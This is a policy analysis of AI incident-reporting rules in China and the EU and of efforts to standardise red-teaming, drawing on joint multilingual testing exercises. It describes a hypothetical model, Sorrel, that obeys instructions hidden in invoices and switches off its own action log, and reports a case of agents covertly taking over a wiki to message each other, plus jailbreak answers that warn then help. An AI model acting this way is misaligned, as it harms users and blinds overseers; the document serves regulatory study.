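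| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| People whose daily life it disrupts, for example by cutting off water or medical care | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Views of illegal or harmful content on a hacked website | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

These figures come mainly from the translation in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), which sets the disruption threshold at 10 million people for both of the higher grades. AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) gives 1 million for the middle grade, which fits the steps between grades in the other rows.

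Anything smaller is a "general" incident, and lawyers disagree about whether operators must report those. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* reads the rules as covering every grade, while Zhong Lun and Morgan Lewis read them as covering only the top three. The narrower reading is more convincing because Article 4 limits the duty to the top three grades, according to China Law Library's full translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, and AnJie Broad found that the official online form offers only those three.

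The deadline depends on who runs the network:

- one hour for critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- two hours for central government bodies
- four hours for everyone else, including most AI companies

Most AI companies would report to the CAC's provincial office, which has one more hour to pass major incidents on to the national office. The EU's deadlines for serious AI incidents are measured in days. In China Law Library's translation, the operator's duty to report begins when it becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors its systems badly may discover an incident late and still meet the deadline.

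A company can't learn much in four hours, so its first report may cover only the basic facts, such as which system failed, what harm resulted and what the company has done about it. The accounts differ on when the rest is due. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours, the official form gives 72 hours after the first report, and Zhong Lun gives no fixed time. A full review of causes, responsibility and lessons is due within 30 days after the company has dealt with the incident.

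The penalties come from other laws. If the failure also breaches China's personal information law, the fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. A company may get a lighter penalty, or none, if it had reasonable protections, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time.

### When an AI failure counts as an incident

The Measures don't mention AI in any of their 14 articles. They define an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and business applications in it, and that adversely affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be a software defect as well as an attack, so the definition clearly includes some AI failures.

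If an AI agent that maintains a retailer's servers deleted the retailer's order database, at a cost of 6 million yuan, the retailer would probably have four hours to report the incident, even though nobody hacked the system. The retailer's contract with the agent's supplier should require the supplier to tell the retailer about the problem promptly and help with the report. A chatbot company that accidentally exposed the personal details of 1.2 million users would face the same deadline.

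The Measures are poorly suited to cases where a chatbot harms its users. If a chatbot encourages a man to kill himself, it has not damaged a network or any data, and the grading guide has no criterion for deaths or injuries. The Measures are also poorly suited to chatbots that produce banned content, because in Morgan Lewis' translation the criterion for such content covers only websites and platforms that an attacker has tampered with. A regulator could use the guide's catch-all category for other threats to public order, but it would still have to argue that a chatbot giving harmful answers is a damaged "business application".

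The 2023 Interim Measures partly fill this gap for illegal content. A provider that discovers its service has generated such content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, but the Measures set no deadline in hours.

Another set of rules covers some near misses. Since January 2025, companies that process data on networks have had to report a security defect in a product within 24 hours if the defect threatens national security or the public interest, according to Latham & Watkins. If a company found that a prompt made its chatbot reveal strangers' medical records, it might have to report the flaw even if no one had exploited it.

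## Attempts at an international standard for red-teaming

No international body has agreed on a test for frontier models, or on how to run one, although China has tied its fixed test to chatbot registration. The main project, at the standards organisations ISO and IEC, is at an early stage. Guidance from other bodies mostly covers benchmarks, which are easier to standardise because every model gets the same questions. Institutes from nine countries and the EU have also tested the same models together, and much of what they learned is about how a test can go wrong.

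### What exists in late 2026

ISO and IEC registered a red-teaming project on 15 April 2025 as Part 7 of 42119, a series on testing AI. They gave it stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. The German standards body DIN still listed it as an approved work item in late August 2026, in an entry titled *Artificial intelligence*. Models would have become four to eleven times as capable at hacking in those 16 months, based on AISI's two estimates of how fast such skills double.

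The document will be a Technical Specification, which ISO uses when a subject isn't settled enough for a full standard. It offers guidance that nobody will have to follow unless a law or contract requires it. It is also meant for every kind of AI system, from spam filters to frontier models, so it is unlikely to specify how many attacks a test needs.

Part 8 of the series may prove more useful to regulators. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed it, with a focus on benchmarking and red-teaming. It would contain both requirements and guidance for systems that take text and produce text, along with methods for interpreting test results. But ISO/IEC describes it as building on Part 7, which isn't finished.

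In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing AI Act standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). There seems to be no request yet for standards on general-purpose models, and delays to the high-risk standards suggest that one would take a long time to fulfil. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced "exceptional" measures to have the high-risk standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Critics objected that a smaller group weakens the principle of consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

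CEN and CENELEC adopted one of the standards, on quality management, in July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). A standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only once the European Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. For frontier models, the Code of Practice remains the document to follow.

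The US standards institute NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation have drafted voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A companion report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmarks.

The institutes that test models for governments belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It completed its first guidance in July 2026, 20 months after its founding. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still cited NIST's public draft and excluded red-teaming from its scope, because the network reasoned that new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests. That is sensible, but the institutes with the most experience of attacking models have yet to publish joint guidance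 on how to do it.

Another document, AEF-1, covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes it as a set of minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation.

| Document | Standing | What it fixes | What it leaves to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Early project, voluntary | Definitions, how to plan and run tests, how to document findings | Its scope mentions no metrics, pass marks or qualifications for testers |
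| NIST AI 800-2 | Public draft, voluntary | How to choose, run and report an automated benchmark | Attacks that adapt to a model's answers |
| NAAIMES guidance | Complete, voluntary | Defining the aim in advance, scoring all models alike, checking automated judges against people | Red-teaming, most questions about AI agents, interpreting results |
| AEF-1 | Published, voluntary | The evaluator's access, computing power, time and freedom to choose methods | Which attacks to try and how to score them |

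None of these documents would let a regulator decide whether a model has passed a red-team test.

### Three rounds of testing together

The network's members have published results from three joint exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. The US institute's part covered 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Adan and colleagues found no exercise later than July 2025, so none of the three covers the models AISI tested in 2026.

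The second exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute gave each model up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. An automated judge marked the answers, and then people who knew the language marked them again.

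On average, the human markers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptance rates were mostly slightly lower in other languages than in English, but on privacy the best of those languages scored higher than English by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, the markers accepted only about half the answers from at least one model.

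The automated judge's verdicts differed from the human markers' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The differences most often arose from answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help. For example, one prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The answer recommended consulting a lawyer but also explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage. The automated judge rated the answer acceptable because of the warning, while the human marker thought the detail encouraged the test.

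Some disagreements had more to do with the prompts than the models. One prompt was meant to make the model infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which marked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no copyright reason to refuse.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chatbots to AI agents, which can use tools such as email and bank transfers. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the institutes' results on 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Depending on the language, a larger closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and a smaller open one passed 14% to 35%. Two automated judges disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks.

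These pass rates reflect both safety and skill. An agent that failed a harmless task because it couldn't work the tools got the same mark as one that did harm. In other tasks, incompetence raised the pass rate. The smaller model scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information, and the Canadian team thought this was because it was worse at following malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

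Seah and colleagues also blamed translation. Translating an agent's tools involves changing parts of their code, and a tool fails if a name is changed in the task but not in the tool. Markers also differed, with some marking every result as a pass or fail and others more willing to call a result unclassifiable. That may be why the French team reports a 60% English pass rate for the larger model and the Canadian team reports 57.1%.

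The cybersecurity part of the exercise is the closest the network has come to evaluating a test method itself. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks, ten times each, and then changed one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office's role as contributing technical expertise. Taking part also gave the office, as a future regulator, practice in running such tests.

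Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. The choice of benchmark made the most, as Model E solved about two-thirds of the tasks in one and a tenth in the other. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, mattered for only one of the two models. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on the easier benchmark by 39%. (The report's closing summary attributes the drop to Model F, apparently by mistake.)

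Faulty test environments may also have lowered the scores. On the easier benchmark, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py".

In chemistry, standards bodies often check a new method by having several laboratories measure the same sample independently. The joint exercises included little independent repetition of this kind. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests for every language, and only Japan and Australia repeated any of them, in one language each. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise, although Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud. The exercises are therefore better evidence of how scores vary between languages, judges and settings than of whether two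 institutes would reach the same conclusion about a model.

### Prescribe the test, the process or the tester

A regulator that can't wait for a standard has three options. It can prescribe the test, as China does. It can prescribe the process and leave the choice of attacks to the company, as the EU's Code mostly does. Or it can approve the testers and let them decide how to test. AEF-1 and California's auditor registry are steps toward the third option.

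Suppose a company wants to release Sorrel, a model that pays invoices and answers customers for small businesses. Sorrel has three faults that the company doesn't know about:

- Asked in Kiswahili how to set up a fake charity, it warns that this is illegal and then explains how.
- It obeys instructions hidden in invoices, so a fraudster can redirect a payment with a line of white text.
- After about six hours of continuous work, it switches off the log of its own actions because logging slows it down.

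With a prescribed test, the regulator puts 1,000 questions to Sorrel, 100 in each of ten languages, and requires safe answers to 95%. Sorrel gives dangerous answers to 20 of the Kiswahili questions and none of the others, so it passes with 98%. It would fail if each language had its own pass mark, since it scores only 80% in Kiswahili. Even then, an automated judge might accept the 20 answers because they include warnings, as the judge did in the second joint exercise. The list of questions doesn't reveal Sorrel's other two faults. The advantage is that every company faces the same test, including those that would never have thought to test in Kiswahili.

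If the regulator prescribes the process instead, the company must list the ways its customers could be harmed, attack the model in each scenario and record the results. Because Sorrel handles invoices, the company would very likely test for hidden instructions and find the second fault. It might leave out Kiswahili because it has no customers in East Africa, and stop each session after an hour to save money. An official who read the records could object to both decisions. This design depends on someone reading the records before release, but the EU's Code lets companies submit the Model Report as late as the day the model goes on the market.

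An approved outside team could test Sorrel however it liked. A good team would probably find the hidden instructions within a day, and might discover the problem with the log if it happened to leave the model running overnight. Whether it found the Kiswahili fault would depend on who was on the team. A second approved team might find different faults, so a clean report on Sorrel would be hard to compare with a clean report on a competing model.

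Approving testers also requires a way to measure their skill. Laboratories that analyse drinking water have to measure samples whose contents the examiner already knows, and a regulator could similarly test red teams on models with known faults. Checking only a team's qualifications and independence would be easier, but it wouldn't show whether the team could find faults.

Requiring approval could also exclude the people most likely to notice the first fault. Adan and colleagues looked at eight evaluations with African evaluators, and none documented all the minimum conditions in AEF-1, although few academic evaluations anywhere would. If a regulator required every tester to meet those conditions, most approved teams would come from a few rich countries. A better rule would require developers and governments to supply the access and computing power, so that a qualified team in Nairobi wouldn't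 need its own.

For a frontier model, a prescribed test is the weakest of the three designs on its own, because it leaves no room to follow up surprising results. It works better as a minimum, alongside a duty to document the process and an outside team with time to explore. Most of the effort should go into the outside team, since a company following its own plan could miss two of Sorrel's faults.

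### Published questions and sealed ones

Anyone can download the prompts from the second joint exercise. This lets other researchers check them, but it also lets a developer train a model on them, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the model would handle new questions. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk.

NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that interpret images, so it isn't yet evidence that sealed tests work for red-teaming. The developer may also see a sealed question the first time it is used, if the model runs on the company's own servers. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by forbidding signatories to store outside evaluators' prompts without permission.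 A regulator could also run the model on its own computers or replace the questions after each test.

Tests contain mistakes, and secrecy makes them harder to find. A company whose model failed a sealed test because of a misnamed file would have no way of finding out. In the joint exercises, the Canadian team noticed the expired copyright, which suggests that a second institute should inspect the questions before testing begins. Regulators could also publish retired questions and let companies challenge individual results in confidence.

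### Methods that age, details that stay secret

Between the second and third joint exercises, which Adan and colleagues date to February and July 2025, the institutes moved from testing chatbots to testing agents and from using one automated judge to using two. A standard that required the February method would have been out of date by the end of the summer.

A standard should not fix details that soon go out of date, such as the number of tokens a model may use in a test. In the third exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no extra successes. Less than a year later, AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt on its much harder cyber ranges. A limit of 2.5 million would have made Mythos look far weaker than it was. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several limits on a comparable model and choosing one beyond the point where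 more tokens stop helping, a method that can remain valid for years even as the limit changes.

A standard could list attacks and settings in an annex that experts revise every few months, separate from stable parts such as definitions and record-keeping. China already suggests monthly updates to its question banks. Frequent revision could make results from different years impossible to compare, so a regulator would need to keep some questions unchanged and secret.

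Some parts of the annex could never be public. Testing whether a model helps with nerve agents requires questions and model answers that would be useful to an attacker. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute proposes "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous data and details of jailbreaks. Readers could then see, for example, that three of a team's 400 attempts had worked, but only a cleared government laboratory could check whether those three answers were dangerous.

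Standard reporting templates are the easiest of these proposals to adopt now. The joint exercises suggest what to include:

- the model version, its safeguards and the languages tested
- the number of attempts and the limits on each
- how often the automated judge disagreed with people
- how many attempts ran into a fault in the test environment

Seah and colleagues also want every report to give sample sizes and confidence intervals. Companies already have the counts but, as Kaur found, seldom publish them. But a template wouldn't make different tests comparable. Seah and colleagues warn against directly comparing pass rates from the second and third joint exercises, even though both have detailed published methods, because the models, tasks and languages had changed.

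## The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test for serious harm and to report it. Under point (c), they must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. In July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

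Article 3(49) defines a serious incident. The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days and lists what a report must contain, but it applies only to its signatories. Point (c) itself includes none of these details.

### Four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- death, or serious harm to someone's health
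- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the fullest official explanation of these terms. The Commission wrote it for a different duty, which covers high-risk systems such as recruitment software, and stated that it does not deal with reports under Article 55. But both duties use the same definition, so the draft is the best indication of how officials would apply that definition to a frontier model.

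Serious harm to health includes a life-threatening illness, an injury that puts someone in hospital, and even a temporary impairment of a bodily function. It also includes psychological illness that keeps a person from significant life activities, a harm especially relevant to chatbots.

Critical infrastructure means whatever is necessary to provide an essential service, such as electricity or drinking water. A disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives or basic supplies. It is irreversible if it destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, contaminates soil or water, or corrupts essential records that nobody can restore. On this reading, a failure that blacked out a country for a day but left every machine and record intact would not count as an infrastructure incident. It might still be reportable if someone who depended on a ventilator died.

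The wording on rights is the hardest to apply. Unlike the other three entries, it does not include the word "serious". If a chatbot shows one user another user's medical history, that probably breaches EU data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right, so on a literal reading the provider must report it. The Commission's draft is much narrower and would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights). One example is a recruitment system that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports they don't need to act on.

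The practical argument is good because a popular chatbot might commit small privacy breaches every day. The legal argument is weaker because a court could treat the missing word as deliberate, and the Commission's guidance does not bind courts. A cautious provider would therefore report a borderline case.

The Commission judges damage to property mainly by whether the property can still serve its purpose. The draft also says, a little confusingly, that the cost is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price, or €10,000 for a €200,000 machine. The part on the environment has little detail and still contains a placeholder for examples.

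### "Directly or indirectly"

Under the draft guidance, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form would not have occurred" without the incident. The cause can be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system's misreading of a medical image counts as a cause of harm to the patient, even though a doctor, relying on the misreading, made the wrong diagnosis.

The draft also covers harm that only probably would not have occurred without the AI system, but it does not settle how probable this has to be. It uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable", which can lead to very different results. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 20 of every 100 tumours, and one who relies on faulty software misses 35. If the software never helps the radiologist find a tumour, it causes 15 of the 35 misses, or 43%. For any one of those 35 patients, the software probably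 did not cause the miss. A provider that applied a more-likely-than-not test to each patient would therefore report none of the 35 cases, even though its product had clearly caused about 15 of them. A "reasonably likely" test would probably cover all 35.

The Commission would limit causation to cases where people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. That limit suits software that reads scans, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Jailbreaks should count as foreseeable misuse because signatories of the Code must test for them. It is harder to say whether a provider should foresee that a lonely user will treat a chatbot as a doctor.

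### A definition about systems, a duty about models

A model is the trained core of an AI product, and a system is the product built around it, with an interface, instructions and often tools such as a web browser. Article 3(49) refers to the malfunctioning of a system, but Article 55 places the duty on the provider of a model. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* calls this a contradiction and attributes it to the late and much-debated addition of general-purpose models to a law about systems.

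The contradiction hardly matters when a company builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but it matters more when another company builds the product. If a bank's AI customer-service agent empties a customer's account, the model's provider could argue that the bank's system malfunctioned and that the model only followed the bank's badly written instructions.

The best reply is in Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, which calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital cannot create a duty, but this one suggests that legislators wanted providers to report harm their models cause inside other companies' products. The Code avoids the problem by referring to the "involvement" of a signatory's model, a term broad enough to cover the bank's agent.

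The word "development" in the recital also matters for models that cause harm before release. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duties in Article 55 apply only once a model is on the market, which was an issue in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. The Code's reporting commitment, however, covers a model's entire life.

### What signatories have agreed to do

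Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* begins with how companies find out about incidents. Signatories must check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and for companies that build on their models to report incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

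Signatories must also consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5 of the Code. The AI Office told signatories at a meeting in July 2026 that this monitoring can include analysis of how people use a model, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. A company that only waits for news stories will learn of some harms months late, after it has deleted the relevant conversations. According to the Code's recitals, information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the company hears of it.

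The first report must contain, as far as the company knows:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved, and what material documents its role
- what the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do

Later reports add a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. They also include any related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. The company must note in the report any information it doesn't yet have.

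The deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm. The table also gives the deadlines for high-risk systems under Article 73.

| What happened | The Code, for models | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
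| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious incident that also breaches EU law across several member states (a "widespread infringement") | No separate deadline | 2 days |

Under the Code, the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm. A company must report even if it only suspects that its model was involved, as long as that involvement is reasonably likely. The Code doesn't specify whether the deadline also runs from when the company forms such a suspicion. It probably should, because otherwise a company could postpone its report by never finishing its investigation.

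Until an incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company itself decides, at least at first, whether it has done so. If several similar incidents happen close together, it may cover them in one set of reports, provided it meets the deadlines for the earliest one. It must keep its records for at least five years.

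### What the Code adds to the Act

The Act's only deadline for Article 55 reports is "without undue delay". The deadlines in days above come from the Code, as does the duty to search newspapers and social media. A provider that has not signed the Code could argue that ten days was too short in a complicated case, though the AI Office would probably judge its timing against the Code's deadlines.

The Code's largest addition is a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which include cyberattacks and cases where a thief, or the model itself, copies the model's weights out of secure storage. Neither is among the four harms in Article 3(49). Stolen weights could help criminals for years, but the theft does not immediately cause deaths or disrupt infrastructure such as power stations.

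The Code's glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over any competing meaning. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach becomes a "serious incident", and so reportable, only once it leads to one of the four harms. The five-day deadline would then only speed up reports of breaches that also caused such a harm, such as property damage. Theft of weights alone would not be reportable, although the Code mentions it by name. But the Code also calls for a reading that serves its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so the AI Office would have the better argument against a signatory. Against a company that had not signed the Code, the Office could rely only on the Act.

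### The template and the promise about blame

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template that providers can use to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) explains that the template is meant to make reports more consistent and transparent. The template follows the Code's list of contents.

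act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* remarks that one would expect a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the template has none. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a separate template for Article 73, does have one. That template also asks for the date of the incident, the date of its detection and the date on which the company realised it was reportable. With those three dates, an official can see where any delay arose. The Code's list asks only when the incident began and ended, so a signatory could provide everything on the list without revealing whether it had met its deadline.

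The Commission holds that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code's recitals include the same principle. act legal compares this with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions. It adds that whether the principle will hold in practice remains to be seen.

Under the Code's statement, a company that reports a death does not concede that its model caused the death unlawfully. But the statement does not stop the AI Office from investigating what the report describes, and a root cause analysis that lists failed safeguards would be a natural place to begin. Aviation authorities face the same difficulty with pilots' reports, and some protect people from punishment for honest mistakes they report themselves. The Code has no such protection for companies, so a company's lawyers will want to phrase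 the root cause analysis carefully.

### A substation failure, date by date

Larkspur, the hypothetical company that released Finch 3, has signed the Code. A software firm has built an agent on Finch 3 that helps a Dutch grid operator balance loads. In March 2027 the agent misreads a sensor and overloads a substation, which destroys a large transformer. Half a town loses power for nine hours, until engineers route electricity around the damage. A replacement transformer will take two years to build.

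| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The transformer fails | None yet, because Larkspur doesn't know about it |
| Tuesday 9 March | The software firm shows Larkspur logs in which Finch 3 gives the command | The two-day deadline starts |
| Thursday 11 March | Larkspur files its first report | Four weeks until the first update |
| Thursday 8 April | Larkspur reports that it has reproduced the error | Four weeks until the next update |
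| Thursday 6 May | Larkspur reports that two other customers were at risk | Four weeks until the next update |
| Thursday 20 May | Larkspur finishes a fix, and its customers now require a person to approve such commands | The incident counts as resolved, and the 60 days start |
| Monday 19 July | Larkspur files its final report, with the root cause analysis | Larkspur must keep the report until at least July 2032 |

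Under the Commission's interpretation, the loss of the transformer makes this an irreversible disruption, even though the power came back the same day. If nobody had known by 11 March whether engineers could repair the transformer, Larkspur should still have filed an initial report. The draft guidance for high-risk systems recommends this in such cases, and the same approach makes sense here.

Larkspur met every deadline, yet the AI Office first heard from it ten days after the failure. The grid operator and the software firm spent eight of those days working out what had happened. If the software firm had emailed Larkspur on 3 March and the message had sat unread in a support queue, the Code would leave open when Larkspur became "aware". It would be reasonable to count from the day the message arrived, since a company can control how quickly it reads its messages.

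### Article 73 and the postponed duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring staff, scoring borrowers and helping to run critical infrastructure. These providers report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, not to the AI Office. They may file an incomplete report first, and must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. For example, a company that updated its software right after an accident and overwrote the logs could breach this rule even if the update made the product safer.

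Companies that use a high-risk system must tell its provider about a serious incident immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Commitment 9 has no equivalent requirement. In the substation case, a 24-hour rule for everyone in the chain could have saved Larkspur most of a week.

The Commission published its draft guidance on 26 September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one. Its consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), offers only the draft. Spain's AI supervisor has already issued its own guide, as Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support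 Compliance* describes. If other countries do the same, a company could face different interpretations of "serious" in, for example, Spain and Germany.

The guidance has become less urgent because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements, and an online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. The earlier date probably makes little difference, because the article has no systems to apply to until the rules that classify systems as high-risk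 take effect.

The delay doesn't cover frontier models, and the Commission has been enforcing the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. So for now, if a hiring tool built on a frontier model discriminates against thousands of applicants, the model's provider may have to report it, but the company that sells the tool doesn't have to.

### Harm that hasn't happened yet

Signatories of the Code must take near misses into account when they assess risks, but they don't have to report one on its own. The AI Office may learn of a near miss only if a serious incident follows and a later report includes the near miss in its data on patterns.

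A 2026 case illustrates the gap in the Code's reporting deadlines. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, passing messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning the agents acted in ways their developer did not intend. According to TNW, nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the deadlines clearly applied.

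Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report but would not say when. Neither side has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil. The takeover happened in the spring, and OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks before the company said anything in public. The report may have been late if the takeover counted as a serious incident. Otherwise, OpenAI was not legally required to send it.

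Outside researchers discovered the takeover, which all existing monitoring had missed. The AI Office has since opened a complaint tool that lets anyone report a suspected breach of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The tool is only for breaches of the law, and strange behaviour by a model may not be one.

The best argument against compulsory near-miss reports is that the AI Office would receive too many. Models misbehave in small ways all the time, and if ten companies each reported 100 such events a day, the office would receive 365,000 reports a year. The Commission makes a similar argument for its narrow reading of rights infringements. A sensible compromise would require companies to report a few kinds of near miss immediately, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and to submit quarterly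 counts of the rest. The wiki takeover would have required an immediate report, even though the worst thing the agents did was write to each other.

### When several systems share the blame

The Commission tests for causation by considering what would have happened without the incident. This test works badly when more than one system is at fault. If two companies' trading agents both start selling, and either one alone would have crashed the market, each company can truthfully claim that the crash would have happened without its agent. The draft's reference to harm "in its concrete form" helps a little, since the crash might have been slower or smaller with only one seller, but a company is unlikely to report on that basis.

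In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz object that the draft guidance assumes each incident involves one system, one failure and one cause. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose, although no single algorithm malfunctioned and the sellers had no explicit agreement. They also cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and nearly a trillion dollars of market value vanished within minutes. They want the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can arise when several systems interact.

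Their criticism of Article 73 applies at least as strongly to frontier models, since thousands of companies may build agents on the same one. If 2,000 shops use agents based on one model and all of them raise prices together, each shop sees an ordinary price rise. Only the model's provider can notice the pattern, and only by comparing traffic across its customers, which its contracts may forbid. The Code's rule on patterns is useful here, but it takes effect only once there is a serious incident to report.

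### Confidential reports to several authorities

Article 78 of the Act, which protects business secrets, covers the information that signatories send to the AI Office under the Code. Companies will report more candidly if they know that competitors won't read their reports. But confidentiality also means that other developers may not hear of a flaw that their own models share, and Commitment 9 does not require anyone to publish the reports or warn the rest of the industry. The AI Office could reduce this risk by circulating short, anonymised summaries, as air-safety bodies do with reports of near collisions.

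Privacy law limits what goes into a report. A root cause analysis has to describe the inputs that led to the harm, and in a chatbot case these may be months of highly personal messages from a user. Signatories may redact a report as far as other EU laws require, so the version officials receive may omit the most revealing parts of the conversation.

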